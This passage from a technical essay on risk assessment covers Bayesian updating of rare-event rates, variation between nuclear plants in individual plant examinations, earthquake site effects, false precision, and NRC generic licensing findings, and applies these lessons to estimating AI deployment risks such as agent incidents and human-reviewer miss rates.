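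Without the prior, ten years with no event rule out only frequencies above about 0.3 a year at 95 per cent confidence, which is 30,000 times the prior mean. A site where the catastrophe was a hundred times likelier than the generic estimate, at 0.001 a year, would still have a 99 per cent chance of a clean decade. Managers could therefore almost certainly say "we've run this for ten years without a disaster" whether their site's risk matched the generic estimate or was a hundred times higher.

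Lin and Johnson (2016), in *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions*, use test calculations to show when a failure-free record starts to affect an estimate. They start with a mean of 10 failures per million hours and update it with failure-free records of different lengths.

| Hours without a failure | Failures the prior mean would predict | Updated mean per million hours |
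|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 3.4 |

The estimate barely changes until the record is long enough that the expected number of failures under the prior is about one. For the catastrophe, at a rate of 0.00001 a year, the expected number of events in ten years is 0.0001.

This weakness also makes the reference class problem worse. If one class gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.0001 a year and another gives 0.00001, the two estimates still differ by a factor of almost exactly ten after ten years without a catastrophe. Local data can settle which class to use when events happen every few years, but the estimate for a catastrophe depends on the class the assessor chose at the start.

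A company can collect local data on the steps that lead to the catastrophe. In its event tree, the electricity company multiplied 0.1 destructive commands a year by a 0.01 chance that the filter misses one and a 0.05 chance that the human reviewer does, which gave 0.00005 catastrophes a year. It would learn almost nothing about that final figure from a few years without a catastrophe. But it could test the reviewer by slipping 100 fake destructive commands into the queue. If the prior for the reviewer's miss rate is Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 0.05, and the reviewer misses 12 of the 100, the updated probability is 13/120, or about 0.11. After a few weeks of testing, the estimate for the whole chain more than doubles, to about 0.00011 a year.

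The company can also count the destructive commands that its safeguards stop. Suppose it starts with a = 0.5 and b = 5 years for the initiating event and logs one such command in its first two years. The estimated frequency rises from 0.1 to 1.5/7 = 0.21 a year. Together, the two changes raise the estimate for the chain to 0.21 × 0.01 × 0.11 = 0.00023 a year, nearly five times the original figure, even though no accident has occurred.

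The quality of these local data depends on the tests. In real use, the reviewer sees only commands that got past the filter, which may be the ones that look most innocent. If the company plants crude test commands that the filter would have caught, the reviewer's score will be too high.

### How much sites differ

The worked example assumed that b was 50 years. To estimate b, analysts need data from many sites, because b depends on how much the sites differ.

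A common mistake is to add up all the events, divide by all the years, and use the uncertainty in that ratio as the prior for one site. In the earlier example, half the sites in an industry lose outside power 0.01 times a year and half lose it 0.19 times. A hundred such sites with twenty years of records each should have about 200 events in 2,000 site-years. The pooled data correspond to a gamma distribution with a = 200 and b = 2,000, which puts the average very close to 0.1 a year. This distribution is right for the industry average but far too narrow as a prior for one site, because it implies that every site has a frequency close to 0.1.

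A hierarchical model avoids the mistake by estimating each site's event frequency together with the distribution of frequencies across sites. It treats each site's frequency as a draw from that distribution. The analyst estimates the distribution from the records of all the sites, then uses it as the prior for any one of them.

The spread in the sites' records can be used to estimate how much their underlying frequencies differ. If every site had a frequency of 0.1 events per year, the number of events in twenty years would have a mean of 2 and, for chance events of this kind, a variance of 2. In the divided industry the mean is also 2, but the variance is 5.24. The excess of 3.24 comes from real differences between sites. Dividing it by 20² gives the variance of the sites' yearly frequencies, 0.0081. The gamma distribution with a mean of 0.1 and that variance has a = 1.23 and b = 12.3 years.

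The two priors have the same mean but treat local evidence very differently:

| Local record over 20 years | Prior for the industry average | Prior for the spread of sites | True frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events | 0.099 | 0.038 | 0.01, almost certainly |
| Four events | 0.101 | 0.162 | 0.19, almost certainly |

With the narrow prior, a site with four events and a site with none get practically the same estimate. The wide prior moves both estimates closer to the true values but doesn't reach them, because a gamma distribution has at most one peak and this industry has two separate groups of sites. An analyst who knew why half the sites had weak power lines would do better to treat the groups as separate classes.

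EPRI's guidelines make the same distinction. The range around an estimate based on one plant's own data reflects statistical uncertainty, whereas the range around a generic estimate should also include variation between plants. Anyone using a range from a generic table therefore needs to know whether it includes that variation.

When events are rare, hierarchical models have little data to work with. If only one site in a hundred has ever had an event, chance and a much higher rate at that site explain its record equally well. The model can then estimate the average rate across sites fairly well, but it can barely estimate how much rates vary between sites, so the result depends heavily on what the analyst assumed about that variation beforehand.

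### When local data contradict the prior

Bayes' theorem produces a posterior even when the prior is unrelated to the local data, so analysts check whether the two conflict before they trust the result. They usually calculate the probability, under the prior, of a local record at least as extreme as the one observed. If that probability is very small, the generic estimate may not apply to the deployment.

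For the pump room, the prior with a = 0.5 and b = 50 gives the following probabilities for twenty years:

- no floods: (50/70)^0.5 = 0.845
- one flood: 0.5 × (20/70) × 0.845 = 0.121
- two or more floods: 1 − 0.845 − 0.121 = 0.034

Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* (2026) attributes a check of this kind to Atwood and colleagues and gives 0.05 as a common cut-off. The station with two floods falls below it. The formula's estimate for that station, 0.036 a year, looks reasonable, but the analyst should find out why the pump room flooded twice before using it. If that pump room lies below the level of a nearby river and most pump rooms don't, the station was never exchangeable with the others.

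An investigation of the site may find nothing unusual. Among a hundred stations to which the prior applies perfectly, three or four would have two or more floods in twenty years by chance, and those stations are the most likely to commission a study. A failed check is a reason to investigate the site, and only the investigation can show whether to keep the prior.

Hoertner and von Linden's *German Risk Study* describes how German analysts in the 1980s tried to estimate the rates of about 50 kinds of component failure at Biblis B, a pressurised-water reactor. They started with failure rates from an earlier phase of the study, most of which came from outside the nuclear industry, and updated them with records from up to eight Swedish plants, one American plant and two German ones. This gave a generic distribution for nuclear plants, which they then updated with Biblis B's own record.

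The method worked as intended for about half of the failure modes. For example, the plant's service water pumps failed to start about as often as expected from the generic data, and the update narrowed the range of the estimate. For the other half, the generic and local data agreed poorly. The pumps that remove heat from the reactor after shutdown failed to start considerably more often than expected from the generic distribution. In over three-quarters of these cases, using the generic data lowered the failure estimate, which made the plant look more reliable than it did from its own record alone.

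Hoertner and von Linden judged compatibility by comparing the curves and didn't report a significance test, but chance can't explain a mismatch in half of the 50 generic distributions. If all 50 had been suitable, a test with a cut-off of 0.05 would have flagged only two or three.

The German analysts suspected the generic data as much as the plant. Nine of the twelve sources covered foreign plants, and the analysts didn't know whether those plants had recorded every failure. Some sources might have counted a pump without its circuit breaker, while the analysts counted both as one component. The foreign plants might have had different designs or maintenance, or might have tested their pumps at intervals other than the four weeks usual in Germany, which would make the conversion from failures per start to failures per hour inaccurate. Some might have included failures while the reactor was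 shut down. These are mostly differences in definition, which statistical methods can't correct unless the analysts know about them.

The analysts replaced the generic prior for independent failures with one that has b = 0 and so borrows no outside experience. This made the range for the service water pumps only slightly wider. For several rare initiating events, they still had to use the experience of all German plants or of plants worldwide. Biblis B had too little experience of its own with failures that disable several components at once, so they used German and worldwide records and examined whether each case could apply to the plant.

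When the prior conflicts with the data, the result can also depend on the software. Generic tables for reactors often use lognormal distributions, which have no simple formula for updating on event counts. Some programs therefore convert them first to a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, while others calculate the answer numerically. Lin and Johnson compared the two approaches for a gas turbine with a prior mean of 0.0085 failures per hour and no failures in 493 hours. The numerical result was almost five times the gamma result. They complained that most programs give users too little information to notice such a conflict.

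Kasperek, who works at the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland, traces much of the error to the conversion and proposes a better one. Lin and Johnson's test prior, for example, has a 95th percentile ten times its median. Matching its mean and variance gives a gamma distribution whose shape parameter a is about 0.16, while Kasperek's method gives about 0.51. After 100,000 clean hours, the first gives a mean of 1.4 failures per million hours and the second gives 3.4, which agrees with the numerical result. When Kasperek compared the new conversion with numerical updates in Leibstadt's full model, the frequency of core damage rose by only 3.7 per cent, although one component failure rate in twenty fell by more than 60 per cent. Errors in single inputs can largely cancel out in a large model, but they can't for a user who takes only one rate from a table.

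For catastrophes, a prior that is far too low will pass the check every year until one happens, because a clean record is what would be expected under that prior. The check can reject the prior only afterwards. Suppose a catastrophe occurred within ten years at a site with a prior mean of 0.00001 a year. The formula would give an updated frequency of 1.5/50,010, or once in 33,000 years, which nobody should believe. The check would correctly reject this prior, because under it the probability of a catastrophe in those ten years was only 0.0001.

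### What reactor rules require

American analysts use the plant's own data first. EPRI says the aim of a data analysis is to put as much of the plant's history as possible into the PRA, and to use well-founded industry information where that history is missing or too thin. The standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society sets requirements for three levels of detail, called Capability Categories I, II and III. In Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC equates Category II with current good practice and expects it to be adequate for most uses.

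In Categories II and III, the standard lets analysts describe the uncertainty in an input using the frequency in the data alone, a Bayesian update or expert judgement. The frequency method divides the total failures from all sources by the total operating time, so an hour at a foreign plant counts as much as an hour at one's own. It also gives wide ranges for reliable equipment, which may never have failed. EPRI recommends Bayesian updating partly because it can weight sources differently and handle records with no failures. Expert judgement is for cases with little or no data.

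If the generic and local data differ greatly, EPRI's guidelines say that the analyst may have to change the sources or regroup the components. They list design and maintenance among the possible reasons. Swiss rules leave less choice of method. According to Kasperek, ENSI-A05 requires plants to use Bayesian updating for component failure rates and for the frequencies of certain initiating events, including fires and floods inside the plant.

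These requirements are feasible because the industry keeps the necessary records. The NRC publishes initiating event frequencies, component failures and joint failures on a continuously updated website. EPRI's guidelines include several pages on counting how often each component starts and how long it runs, because a count of failures alone doesn't show how likely a component is to fail.

### The missing records for AI

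AI developers and users have no comparable source. To build a prior for its coding agent, the hospital would need a population of similar deployments, each with a count of incidents (k) and a measure of exposure (T). A list of AI incidents gives k but not T. Twelve corrupted databases might come from a hundred deployments or from a hundred thousand, a thousandfold difference in frequency. The list also probably omits incidents that nobody noticed or that a company chose not to disclose, and the German analysts raised the same issue about foreign pumps.

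Better records would need to include the model version, the agent's permissions, and which safeguards were on. Without those facts, the hospital can't judge whether its deployment is exchangeable with the others. It also needs a common definition of an incident, because one company may count every deleted file and another only those it couldn't restore. Developers already have some of the exposure data. Anthropic, for example, reported how many contractor chats had run without its filters. But a count of chats doesn't show how many hospitals there were or what each let its agent do.

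Even good records would need a different statistical model from the one used for pumps. A thousand hospitals that use the same AI model share its flaws, and a vendor update can change the frequency of failures at all of them at once. If the model misbehaves only when given a particular unusual instruction, a thousand clean records may mean only that nobody has given it that instruction yet. The formula for the posterior mean assumes a constant rate and independent events, so it would greatly overstate the evidence from those records. The analysts at Biblis B handled joint failures separately for a similar reason, even though they had decades of worldwide experience to draw on.

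Engineers have had to estimate failure rates for unfamiliar technology before. Martz and Bryson (1983) wanted to estimate the hourly failure rate of small manual valves in the shutdown cooling systems of sodium-cooled reactors, of which very few existed. They developed a Bayesian method that can combine up to five types of data of varying relevance. For the valves, they used records from sodium test rigs and one experimental reactor, expert opinions, and seven generic estimates for similar valves in British and American water-cooled reactors.

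The hospital could assemble something similar from the developer's tests, a trial on copies of its own records, expert opinion, and the incident rates of ordinary hospital software. It would have to decide how far to trust each source, and with so little operating data, those decisions would largely determine the result. A few months of logs would start to correct a bad decision about frequent events, such as an agent attempting a change it has no permission to make, but not about an event the hospital expects once in 100,000 years.

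## What industries learned from site-specific studies

Reactor analysts also started with very few cases. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 analysed two American plants and applied the results to the whole industry. Its executive summary discusses the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000 if 1,000 reactors were operating. A single figure for all 1,000 can't show which plants are the most dangerous, just as a worldwide forecast for AI can't show which deployments are.

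*NUREG-1150*, a later NRC study from 1990, covered five plants. A note beside its main results advises caution with any core damage frequency below 10 per million reactor-years, because the analysts may not have considered every kind of event.

The NRC had already made a more ambitious request in November 1988, when it asked every licensee, in Generic Letter 88-20, to examine its own plant for vulnerabilities to severe accidents and report the results. Camp, Dingman and colleagues reviewed the 75 submissions, which covered 108 reactors, in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*. The examinations dealt with accidents that begin inside the plant at full power, including floods from burst pipes, but left out earthquakes and accidents during a shutdown.

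### How far the reactors differed

The NRC's draft review from November 1996, *Individual Plant Examination Program*, sorts boiling-water reactors, which make steam inside the reactor vessel, into three groups by age of design. The middle group has 21 reactors, with an average core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years. Individual figures range from 0.09 to 80, a factor of almost 900. One two-reactor plant has figures far below the rest, and without a few such outliers the group spans a factor of about ten.

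If the plants' own figures were right, the group average was four times too low for the riskiest reactor and more than 200 times too high for the safest. The underestimate, though smaller, matters more to people living nearby because it makes a reactor look safer than it is.

Averages also concealed which accidents mattered at a given plant. These are the figures for the same 21 reactors, per million reactor-years:

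| Type of accident | Average | Highest | Share of a plant's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of outside power and emergency generators | 7 | 30 | 0 to 90% |
| Upset followed by loss of water injection | 7 | 50 | Under 5% to 85% |
| Upset followed by loss of heat removal | 2 | 9 | 0 to 30% |
| Control rods fail to stop the chain reaction | 1 | 4 | Under 5% to 80% |
| Pipe breaks and other leaks | 1 | 8 | Under 5% to 20% |
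| Floods inside the plant | 0.5 | 7 | 0 to 25% |

Control rod failure contributes about 5 per cent of the risk at nuclear plants on average, but 80 per cent at one plant. The highest frequency for this accident is 4 per million, so that plant's total risk was at most 5 per million. A manager there who copied the industry's priorities would have spent most of the safety budget on generators and pumps, even though control rod failure was the plant's main risk.

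Narrowing the reference class helped less than one might expect. Camp and colleagues divided pressurised-water reactors, which keep the reactor water liquid and make steam in a second circuit, by manufacturer and layout. One group of Westinghouse plants generally had the highest frequencies and the Babcock & Wilcox plants the lowest, but the difference between the two groups' averages was about as large as the spread within either group. Boiling-water reactors had lower frequencies on average than pressurised-water reactors, partly because they have more ways to inject water. Still, many boiling-water reactors had higher frequencies than many pressurised-water reactors.

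### Differences in the plants

Much of the spread came from differences in support systems, which supply the emergency equipment with electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air. Losing one support system can disable several emergency systems at once, and support system designs vary greatly from plant to plant. Two plants with the same reactor and emergency pumps can therefore have very different frequencies of core damage.

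Among the oldest group of boiling-water reactors, the batteries that keep instruments and valves working in a blackout had an estimated life of 2 to 12 hours, depending partly on whether staff disconnect nonessential equipment. Plants with more emergency generators generally had a lower risk from blackouts, but at Hope Creek the layout of the cooling water system undid the benefit of having several. An outsider who adjusted the generic estimate by counting generators would have moved it in the wrong direction for that plant.

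Differences between plants can also offset each other. Some plants built by Combustion Engineering lack the relief valves needed to cool the core by pumping water in and letting hot water out. Adjusting only for the missing valves would make these plants look considerably riskier. But most of these plants can lower the pressure in their steam generators and use another water supply, so the missing valves made less difference than Camp and colleagues would otherwise have expected.

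Big Rock Point, a small plant on Lake Michigan, shows why it can be hard to separate a plant's features from its analysts' choices. Leaks accounted for 80 per cent of its core damage frequency but were unimportant at the other plants in its group. If the normal system for recirculating water failed after a leak, operators were required to keep pumping in water from outside until the containment had filled to a certain level, then stop to avoid overstressing the shell. The reactor would slowly lose its water, and the core could be damaged several days later. The limit on filling was a real feature of the plant, but the analysts also assumed that nobody would repair the recirculation system during those days, which the NRC called pessimistic.

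### Differences in the analyses

Dresden's two reactors had by far the largest contribution from loss of heat removal in the oldest group. Their analysts counted on few of the available ways to remove heat, leaving out the main condenser, a separate shutdown cooling system, and containment venting. Analysts at three other plants in the group counted on venting and other methods, and reported much smaller contributions. Dresden's analysts had reasons for their exclusions. For example, they thought venting would come too late to save the pumps. But an outsider comparing the totals would attribute the whole difference to safety, when part of it came from which methods the analysts counted.

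In other cases, one team modelled a failure that another team dismissed. Nine Mile Point 1 and Oyster Creek each had five pumps circulating water through the reactor, with seals that might leak if they lost cooling in a blackout. The Nine Mile Point 1 team modelled the leaks, while the Oyster Creek team assumed they were too small to matter. The choice had little effect here, because the Nine Mile Point 1 team found that the leaks added very little to the risk. It could matter more at other plants. Camp and colleagues thought the oldest boiling-water reactors had lower frequencies for some accidents partly because their passive condensers were more reliable than the steam-driven pumps that replaced them in later designs. They added that some owners had generally ignored seal leaks, and that such leaks would make the condensers ineffective.

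More careful analysis could make a plant look worse. When high-pressure water escapes into piping outside the containment, the hot, wet conditions may disable other equipment in the building. The NRC found that the highest reported frequencies for this accident generally came from owners who had explicitly modelled those conditions. Similarly, only three of the six submissions for the oldest group reported a frequency for core damage caused by internal floods, but the missing figures in the other three were not evidence of lower flood risk.

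Even a study of one plant could carelessly apply a result to a case it didn't fit. To estimate how much radioactive material an accident would release, owners could either calculate it for their own plant or reuse a calculation for a similar containment and release path. Many analysed a few representative accidents and applied the results to the rest. The NRC considered this generally reasonable, but found a few cases in which owners had used the result for a small release to represent an accident that could cause a large one.

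Analysts had more freedom in estimating human error than in estimating equipment failure. Camp and colleagues were particularly concerned that owners rated similar actions so differently at different plants. Some of this variation is legitimate, since crews have different instructions and different amounts of time. But few operators have ever had to perform these actions in a real accident, so analysts had little data to check their estimates against.

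### Twin reactors

If two plants are nearly identical, a large difference in their results is more likely to come from the analysis than from the plants. Lochbaum (2000) used this argument against the examinations in *Failing the Grade*. He was a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that wanted the NRC to stop using such studies to relax safety requirements.

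The nuclear plants at Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built to the same standardised design. According to the owners' figures, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to lead to core damage at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee shared a design and an owner, yet the first calculation put the likelihood of an accident about 13 times higher at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

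Twin reactors can stand on different power grids, and their owners can train operators differently, so Lochbaum's treatment of such gaps as proof of bad analysis is too strong in general. The two Indian Point plants had separate owners, and the difference of a little over 25 per cent between their results needs no special explanation. Watts Bar is better evidence for his case, because its two results differed by a factor of more than six. Analysts' choices produced that difference unless the owner made major improvements between the two calculations.

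He also criticised assumptions that nearly all the examinations shared. Analysts assumed that plants complied with every safety requirement and had no design errors, although owners reported more than a thousand violations and hundreds of design problems a year. Because a shared assumption can lower every estimate without making the estimates differ, close agreement between plants would not have shown that the estimates were right.

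Missing events have a similar effect, and they distort low estimates the most. Suppose each of the 21 reactors has an additional risk of 5 per million reactor-years from events its analysts left out. The highest frequency rises only from 80 to 85, but the lowest rises from 0.09 to 5.09, so the original estimate was 57 times too low. The ratio between the two falls from almost 900 to 17. This is a good reason to take the warning in *NUREG-1150* seriously, especially for a figure as low as 0.09, which is more than a hundred times below the level at which the warning starts to apply.

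### When the average is the better guess

The spread in reported estimates combines real differences with errors of analysis. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

variance of reported estimates = variance of true risks + variance of analysis errors

Because these risks differ by large factors, we compare their base-10 logarithms, where a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. Suppose the reported estimates in an industry have a standard deviation of 0.5 on this scale, a factor of about 3.2. To find out how much of this spread is error, the regulator asks several teams to analyse the same plant, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, a factor of about 2.5. The true risks then have a variance of 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3, a factor of about two.

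In this invented industry, a plant's own study is typically wrong by a factor of 2.5, and the industry average by a factor of two. A plant would therefore do better using the average than relying on its own study alone. Combining the two would be better still, reducing the typical error to a factor of about 1.7. The combination gives a weight of 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 to the logarithm of the plant's own estimate and 0.64 to the industry's average logarithm.

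If the teams had agreed to within a standard deviation of 0.1, the same calculation would put 96 per cent of the weight on the plant's own study. So a wide spread in an industry's results is not enough to justify replacing generic estimates with specific ones. Someone also has to find out how far two competent teams would disagree about one site. The calculation assumes the teams' errors are independent and average to zero. An error shared by all the teams would remain in the combined estimate.

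This formula applies to the total frequency. A site study can be worth paying for even if its total is unreliable, because it may reveal something to fix. Owners of boiling-water reactors identified improvements such as a portable power supply for charging batteries, cross-connections between electrical systems, and better training for operators. An engineer who sees that a battery will run out after two hours can address the problem without knowing the core damage frequency to within a factor of ten.

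### Studies that went out of date

A detailed study also loses value faster than a rough one, since it depends on more facts that can change. Callan (1997), in *Quarterly Status for the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Implementation Plan*, told the NRC's commissioners that many of the individual examinations were out of date. NRC staff stopped using the examinations to brief inspectors about particular plants and told inspectors to look for supplementary information, including the owners' current PRAs where available.

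Lochbaum noted that owners prepared new assessments when they modified their plants, but few submitted them to the NRC, so the public had only the old versions. A published estimate can therefore appear specific to a plant even when it no longer describes that plant accurately.

Some examinations may have had the opposite problem and included improvements that hadn't been made yet. According to Callan, the NRC planned to check whether owners had taken the actions they had announced, and to audit improvements they had already counted in their results. If an owner had counted a new generator but not installed it, the estimate didn't match the actual plant.

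Callan also reported on Comanche Peak, a plant in Texas whose analysts spent five days with reviewers in July 1997. The reviewers found that the plant's model had missed some ways in which an accident could end safely, which would make its result too high. Its assumptions about repairs were optimistic, which would make the result too low, and it didn't yet contain all the plant's own performance data. The reviewers considered these weaknesses minor and correctable. The model's limited scope mattered more. Adding earthquakes and other external events, along with accidents during shutdown, would bring the frequency close to 100 per million reactor-years. The result for accidents inside the plant at full power would therefore understate the plant's whole risk, however good the model was.

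### Earthquakes and the ergodic assumption

Earthquake specialists can distinguish differences between sites from chance more directly, because an instrument can record many earthquakes at the same place. Without such records, they assume that shaking varies over time at one place as much as it varies across many places, which they call the ergodic assumption.

Suppose an equation predicts the strength of shaking from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Actual shaking differs from the prediction for three reasons:

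ln(actual shaking) = ln(predicted shaking) + E + S + W

E is the difference due to the earthquake, which may have been unusually violent for its magnitude. S is the lasting effect of the site, such as soft soil that amplifies every earthquake. W is what remains, and it varies from one earthquake to the next at the same site. If the three are independent, their variances add up. With invented numbers, these might be

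total variance = 0.12 between earthquakes + 0.16 between sites + 0.21 within a site = 0.49

The ergodic assumption treats all 0.49 as chance, as if a site on soft soil might behave like solid rock in the next earthquake. Engineers who know S for their site can remove the 0.16, leaving 0.33.

Now suppose an earthquake of a certain size happens near a plant once in 50 years on average, and the predicted shaking is one-quarter of what the plant can withstand. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the results are:

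| What the engineers assume about the site | Chance that one earthquake exceeds the limit | Average time between such events |
|---|---|---|
| Effect unknown, all variation treated as chance | 2.4% | 2,100 years |
| Known to have no effect (S = 0) | 0.8% | 6,300 years |
| Known to amplify shaking by about half (S = 0.4) | 4.3% | 1,200 years |
| Known to weaken shaking by about a third (S = −0.4) | 0.09% | 53,000 years |

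The 2.4 per cent in the first row is correct as an average over all sites. However, the plant on ground that amplifies shaking would exceed its limit nearly fifty times as often as the plant on ground that weakens it. An insurer covering plants across the country could use the average, but each plant's engineers need an estimate for their own ground.

Knowing the site's location isn't enough. The engineers must estimate S, and that estimate introduces an uncertainty of its own. If records from other places show how violent each earthquake was, and the site has n recordings, the remaining variance in the estimate of S is

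1 / (1/0.16 + n/0.21)

With no recordings, the remainder is still 0.16, so a site-specific calculation gains nothing. It falls to 0.09 with one recording, 0.03 with five, and 0.01 with twenty. The engineers must add this remainder to the 0.33.

Engineers would be wrong to remove the 0.16 just because the study is "site-specific" and then assume that S is zero because nobody has measured it. This would cut the estimated risk from 2.4 per cent to 0.8 per cent without any observations, by ignoring the difference between sites that was the reason for the study.

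When earthquake recordings are scarce, analysts turn to models and expert opinion. The NRC course on reactor risk describes a formal procedure for this, with four levels of effort. At the first level, one analyst relies on the literature and personal experience. At the fourth, a facilitator organises a panel whose members examine the evidence together in workshops, defend their judgements and revise them, while reviewers take part throughout. The procedure is meant to represent the range of informed opinion rather than the view of one analyst hired by the owner. The course warns that users may still treat the outcome as "the final solution".

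### False accuracy

Jackson and colleagues report that participants in their 2026 workshop on AI risk modelling doubted whether the available data justified more complex models. They warned that where evidence is sparse or biased, a finer breakdown may give "a false sense of accuracy" and make the result very sensitive to poorly supported assumptions.

Breaking a risk estimate into steps can make it less accurate. Suppose an expert can estimate the total risk of an accident to within a factor of ten, while an analyst divides it into a chain of n steps and guesses the probability of each to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in the product is a factor of 3 raised to the power √n, which exceeds ten when there are five or more steps. If every guess errs in the same direction, it is 3 raised to the power n, which exceeds ten when there are three or more.

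| Number of guessed steps | Independent errors | All errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 | 81 |
| 9 | 27 | 19,683 |

A four-step model is about as accurate as the expert's direct estimate, and a nine-step model is less accurate, even with independent errors. But the nine-step model will look more scientific, and the analyst can report its result to three decimal places. Most of the reactor owners similarly submitted a single core damage frequency with no range around it.

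The electricity company could make this mistake with its human reviewer. To estimate how often the reviewer will miss a command, it might separately guess the chances that the reviewer is tired, is distracted, trusts the model too much or misunderstands the repair software. It would do better to measure the overall miss rate by planting commands and counting how many the reviewer misses. Breaking the estimate into parts is useful when the company can measure the parts more easily than the whole.

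Adding variables also adds relationships between them. Jackson and colleagues point out that going from five variables to ten raises the number of pairs from ten to 45. An analyst who thinks the variables are linked must also estimate those links, usually with even less evidence, and the uncertainty in these estimates may cancel the benefit of including them.

Changing the uncertain inputs one at a time shows which of them matter. There is little point in arguing about an input's exact value if the result hardly changes across its plausible range. But if a guess about one human action changes the result from acceptable to unacceptable, the decision depends on that guess, and adding more branches elsewhere in the model won't help.

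Workshop participants leaned towards using several models with different assumptions instead of looking for one best model. Weather forecasters already combine models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Nobody can yet weight models of AI catastrophes by their record, but two models may both show that one safeguard is more valuable than another even if their estimates of the yearly damage differ greatly. Jackson and colleagues consider such agreement useful for choosing safeguards.

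These industries also expect agreement between models built on different assumptions to increase confidence in the result. The size of that increase should depend on how much the assumptions actually differ. Two reactor studies could agree because both assumed the plants were following the rules, even if neither plant was. In the same way, two AI risk models that both assume a company's filter is always on could agree even if it is sometimes off.

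## Generic findings with conditions of use

A separate study of every site is expensive and, as with the reactor examinations, its result can depend on the analysts as much as on the site. Regulators and engineers often use a cheaper method, in which they state a finding for a whole class of sites, list the conditions under which it holds, and require each user to show that its site meets them. Users who can show this skip the full analysis, while the rest must analyse the site, or at least the part of the risk that the unmet condition affects.

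### The bounding test

In its simplest numerical form, the method multiplies the generic estimate by the largest factor by which local conditions could raise it, then compares the result with a limit:

generic estimate × largest local factor < limit

Suppose the generic estimate for a catastrophe is 0.000001 a year and local conditions could raise it by a factor of at most 30. The bounding estimate is then 0.00003 a year. If the regulator's limit is 0.0001, every site in the class passes, and nobody needs to work out the factor for a particular site. If the limit is 0.00001, the bounding estimate exceeds it, and someone has to look at the sites more closely. Some may still be within the limit, since a site with a factor of 2 would have an estimate of only 0.000002 a year.

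A generic finding that fails the test can pass if conditions of use narrow the class of sites it covers. Suppose the factor of 30 is the product of three local differences: a weak power supply could triple the risk, a small night crew could multiply it by five, and old equipment could double it. If the finding covers only sites with a full night crew, the other two differences together could multiply the risk by at most 6.

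| Sites covered | Largest factor | Bounding estimate per year | Under 0.0001? | Under 0.00001? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 30 | 0.00003 | Yes | No |
| Sites with a full night crew | 6 | 0.000006 | Yes | Yes |
| All sites, if the analysts overlooked a factor of 4 | 120 | 0.00012 | No | No |

A manager can check the night crew against the staff rota, which is far easier than estimating the frequency of a catastrophe.

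The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the factor of 30. If nobody can justify that factor, the test fails whatever the limit is. A survey of existing sites is weak justification. The riskiest of the 21 boiling-water reactors had four times the group's average frequency, but the next reactor added to the group could be worse. A better justification is a reason why the factor can't be larger. For example, a safeguard that normally fails one time in twenty can at worst fail every time, so losing it can multiply the risk by at most 20, but the frequency of initiating events has no such maximum.

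The generic estimate must also be justified, because if the true figure could be five times as high as 0.000001, the bounding estimate becomes 0.00015 and exceeds both limits. Multiplying the three factors also assumes that they don't make each other worse. That may be false if a small crew copes well with one power failure a year but badly with three.

### Category 1 and Category 2

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used conditions of use for American nuclear plants since 1996. It licenses a reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for up to 20 years at a time. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of a decision before they make it, so the NRC writes an environmental impact statement for each renewal. Many effects are much the same at every plant. The NRC settles these "Category 1" issues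 once, in a generic statement, and leaves the "Category 2" issues for the owner and the NRC's staff to analyse at each plant. The latest revision, *Renewing Nuclear Power Plant Operating Licenses* (2024), has 59 issues in Category 1 and 20 in Category 2. One more issue, the health effects of electromagnetic fields, has no category because the science is too uncertain.

The NRC's *Appendix B to Subpart A* gives three criteria for Category 1:

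- The effects are the same for all plants, or for all plants with a stated feature such as a certain type of cooling system.
- The NRC can give them a single rating of small, moderate or large. It makes an exception for two issues, one on the disposal of spent fuel and one on collective radiation doses from the fuel cycle.
- The NRC has considered ways to reduce the effects and concluded that further measures at individual plants would probably not be worthwhile.

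An issue that fails any of these goes into Category 2.

Many generic findings apply only to plants with a stated feature. Conflict with other groundwater users is a Category 1 issue for plants that pump less than 100 gallons of groundwater a minute and a Category 2 issue for plants that pump more. The NRC treats harm to fish at cooling water intakes as generic for plants with cooling towers, but not for plants that draw in river or lake water and return it after one pass.

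Even when the condition for a generic finding is known, each case may need to be checked to see whether it meets that condition. Electric shocks from a plant's transmission lines are a small problem if the lines comply with the national electrical code. But the NRC can't tell whether a plant's lines comply without reviewing them, so it puts shocks in Category 2.

A Category 1 issue also needs a plant-specific analysis if new information undermines the generic finding. Owners must report any "new and significant information" they know of about such an issue, and the NRC's staff must also consider any such information. Suppose a plant pumps only 80 gallons a minute, but a drought has left the neighbouring farms' wells nearly dry. The plant meets the condition, but the reasoning behind the condition may no longer apply to it.

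The weakness of this exception is that an owner has to report only what it is aware of, so an owner that never asks about the neighbours' wells may have nothing to report. Outsiders who disagree with a Category 1 finding can't contest it in a plant's licensing hearing unless the NRC's commissioners waive the rule. Otherwise they have to petition the NRC to change the rule for everyone. The NRC intends to review the whole table every ten years.

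### Severe accidents at Limerick

Critics have challenged the NRC's generic findings several times, and the rulings help show which findings deserve to be treated as generic. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a public interest group wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would reduce the harm from a severe accident at the Limerick nuclear station in Pennsylvania. The NRC's staff had reviewed the plant's accident risk, including the results of a PRA, but had neither considered nor rejected any design changes of this kind. The NRC relied instead on a general policy statement in which it had directed its licensing boards not to examine such changes plant by plant, on the grounds that existing plants posed no undue risk.

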